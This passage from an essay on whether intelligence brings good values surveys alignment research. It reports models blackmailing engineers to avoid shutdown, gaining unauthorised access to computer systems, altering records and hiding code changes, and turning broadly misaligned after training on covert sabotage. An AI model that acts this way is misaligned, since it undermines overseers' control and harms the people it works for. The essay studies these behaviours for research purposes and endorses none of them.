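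The more capable of these models had more coherent preferences. But an agent can have coherent preferences without having good ends, as the grass-counter's perfectly transitive preferences show. Mazeika and colleagues also found that some models valued themselves above humans, despite developers' measures to control their behaviour. This finding is harder to reconcile with Railton's hypothesis than with the orthogonality thesis.

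These preferences may not be goals, because the models only said what they preferred. A person might rank charities consistently and never give to any of them. The answer format also gave the models no way to say they didn't care. Mazeika and colleagues think the overall structure of the preferences shows that the models aren't merely repeating biases from their training, but a model could also produce a consistent ranking by learning which outcomes people usually prefer.

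### Bad behaviour that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by saying that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The models seem to have learned from the deception as well as the flawed code.

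Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting bad behaviour as broad but uneven, varying a lot between questions. They tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn one narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal activity when given a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. The narrow training therefore seems to build on something already in the model.

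These results suggest that a model's ends are connected, so developers may be unable to change one without changing others. But Railton's hypothesis is about a connection between good ends and intelligence, so these experiments would support it only if the models also became much worse at understanding the world.

Ends can also spread from one model to another. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was prone to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced this largely to the "teacher", the model that had written its training examples. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of questions removed the tendency to blackmail, but leaving those questions out of the training data didn't.

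One hypothesis they discuss is that, during training, a model in effect infers what sort of assistant would give the answers it is trained on. This could also explain Betley's result, since an assistant that secretly sabotages its users' code probably has other faults. On this hypothesis, a model's ends depend on the character its training examples suggest, and a very capable model might learn a bad character especially well.

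### Teaching a model why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the behaviour of Anthropic's models. Some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers think that the models' safety training had gaps, and that the models fell back on what they had learned from text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

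The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes.

| Further training | Size in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
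| A larger set of examples with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because the AI in those examples doesn't face the dilemma itself. It gives thoughtful advice to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. In other experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

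Dung's professor of moral philosophy gives excellent advice but doesn't care about following it. Learning to give better advice also improved Claude's behaviour when it was tempted. This is some evidence that moral reasoning and moral behaviour are entangled in these models. But the advice also expressed a particular character, so the model may have taken on that character without being moved by the reasons.

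The experiment gives less support to the idea that intelligence leads a system to adopt good ends. All the rows describe versions of the same model, which could plan blackmail before it learned to refuse. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

Another drawback of training on temptations like those in the tests was that it reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits of other situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as a common problem, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This would matter less if capable models acquired good ends by default, because they would tend to behave well even in situations their training hadn't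 covered.

The training in Betley's experiment and the training on advice both had broad effects, and the experiments used different models and tests, so they don't support a general rule that bad ends spread more easily than good ones.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) takes a more favourable view of current models and thinks most of them are pretty well aligned, but remains very worried about future ones. Given the choice, evhub would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would. But Claude 3 Opus came out in early 2024, and much more capable models existed by the time evhub called it a favourite. So even this view doesn't imply that models' ends keep improving as their abilities do.

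### Which goals does training favour?

Even if intelligence doesn't give an AI good goals, some goals may be more common than others because of how AI systems develop and compete. According to one argument, an AI that wants only paperclips must work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its picture of the world changes, while a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake could put all its effort into becoming more capable. After enough competition, the most powerful systems would therefore tend to value intelligence or power for its own sake.

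If this is right, strange goals carry a disadvantage that Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis rules out. But the disadvantage may be small, because a paperclip maximiser would also seek intelligence and power as means to making paperclips. It might need to win only once, if it could then prevent further competition. The argument is also little reassurance, since a system that values intelligence for its own sake needn't value people.

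At present, developers and customers decide which systems survive, and they mostly want useful ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that language models produce answers for other people and get their goals from users' requests. It argues that they therefore lack the drive for self-preservation that natural selection gave organisms. This plausibly describes how they differ from animals, but the blackmail tests show that a model can still act to avoid shutdown when this serves a goal someone has given it.

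Training might also favour finishing a task even when doing so causes harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after the company had deliberately turned off their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It has also reported agents altering records and hiding a code change in simulated workplaces. These cases show that capable models can behave badly, but not that training selected for this behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help settle such questions.

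### What people assume about intelligent machines

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Myers and Everett tested for this expectation in nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In one, 353 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, with either high or low intelligence. The description defined intelligence much as Bostrom does, as skill at achieving one's goals.

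Participants reasonably thought the more intelligent agents would understand morality better, but they also thought these agents would be more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair. In a second study, participants imagined a breakthrough that made the agent much more intelligent. Their ratings of its moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation for the AI and about half as much for Tom.

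These studies are evidence about the participants, not about machines. Some participants may have given the less intelligent AI low ratings because they doubted it could be concerned about anything. Others may have been thinking of real products, whose makers usually try to make them safe as well as capable. In another of the studies, participants trusted the more intelligent AI more but thought it was just as dangerous, so they didn't treat intelligence as a guarantee of safety.
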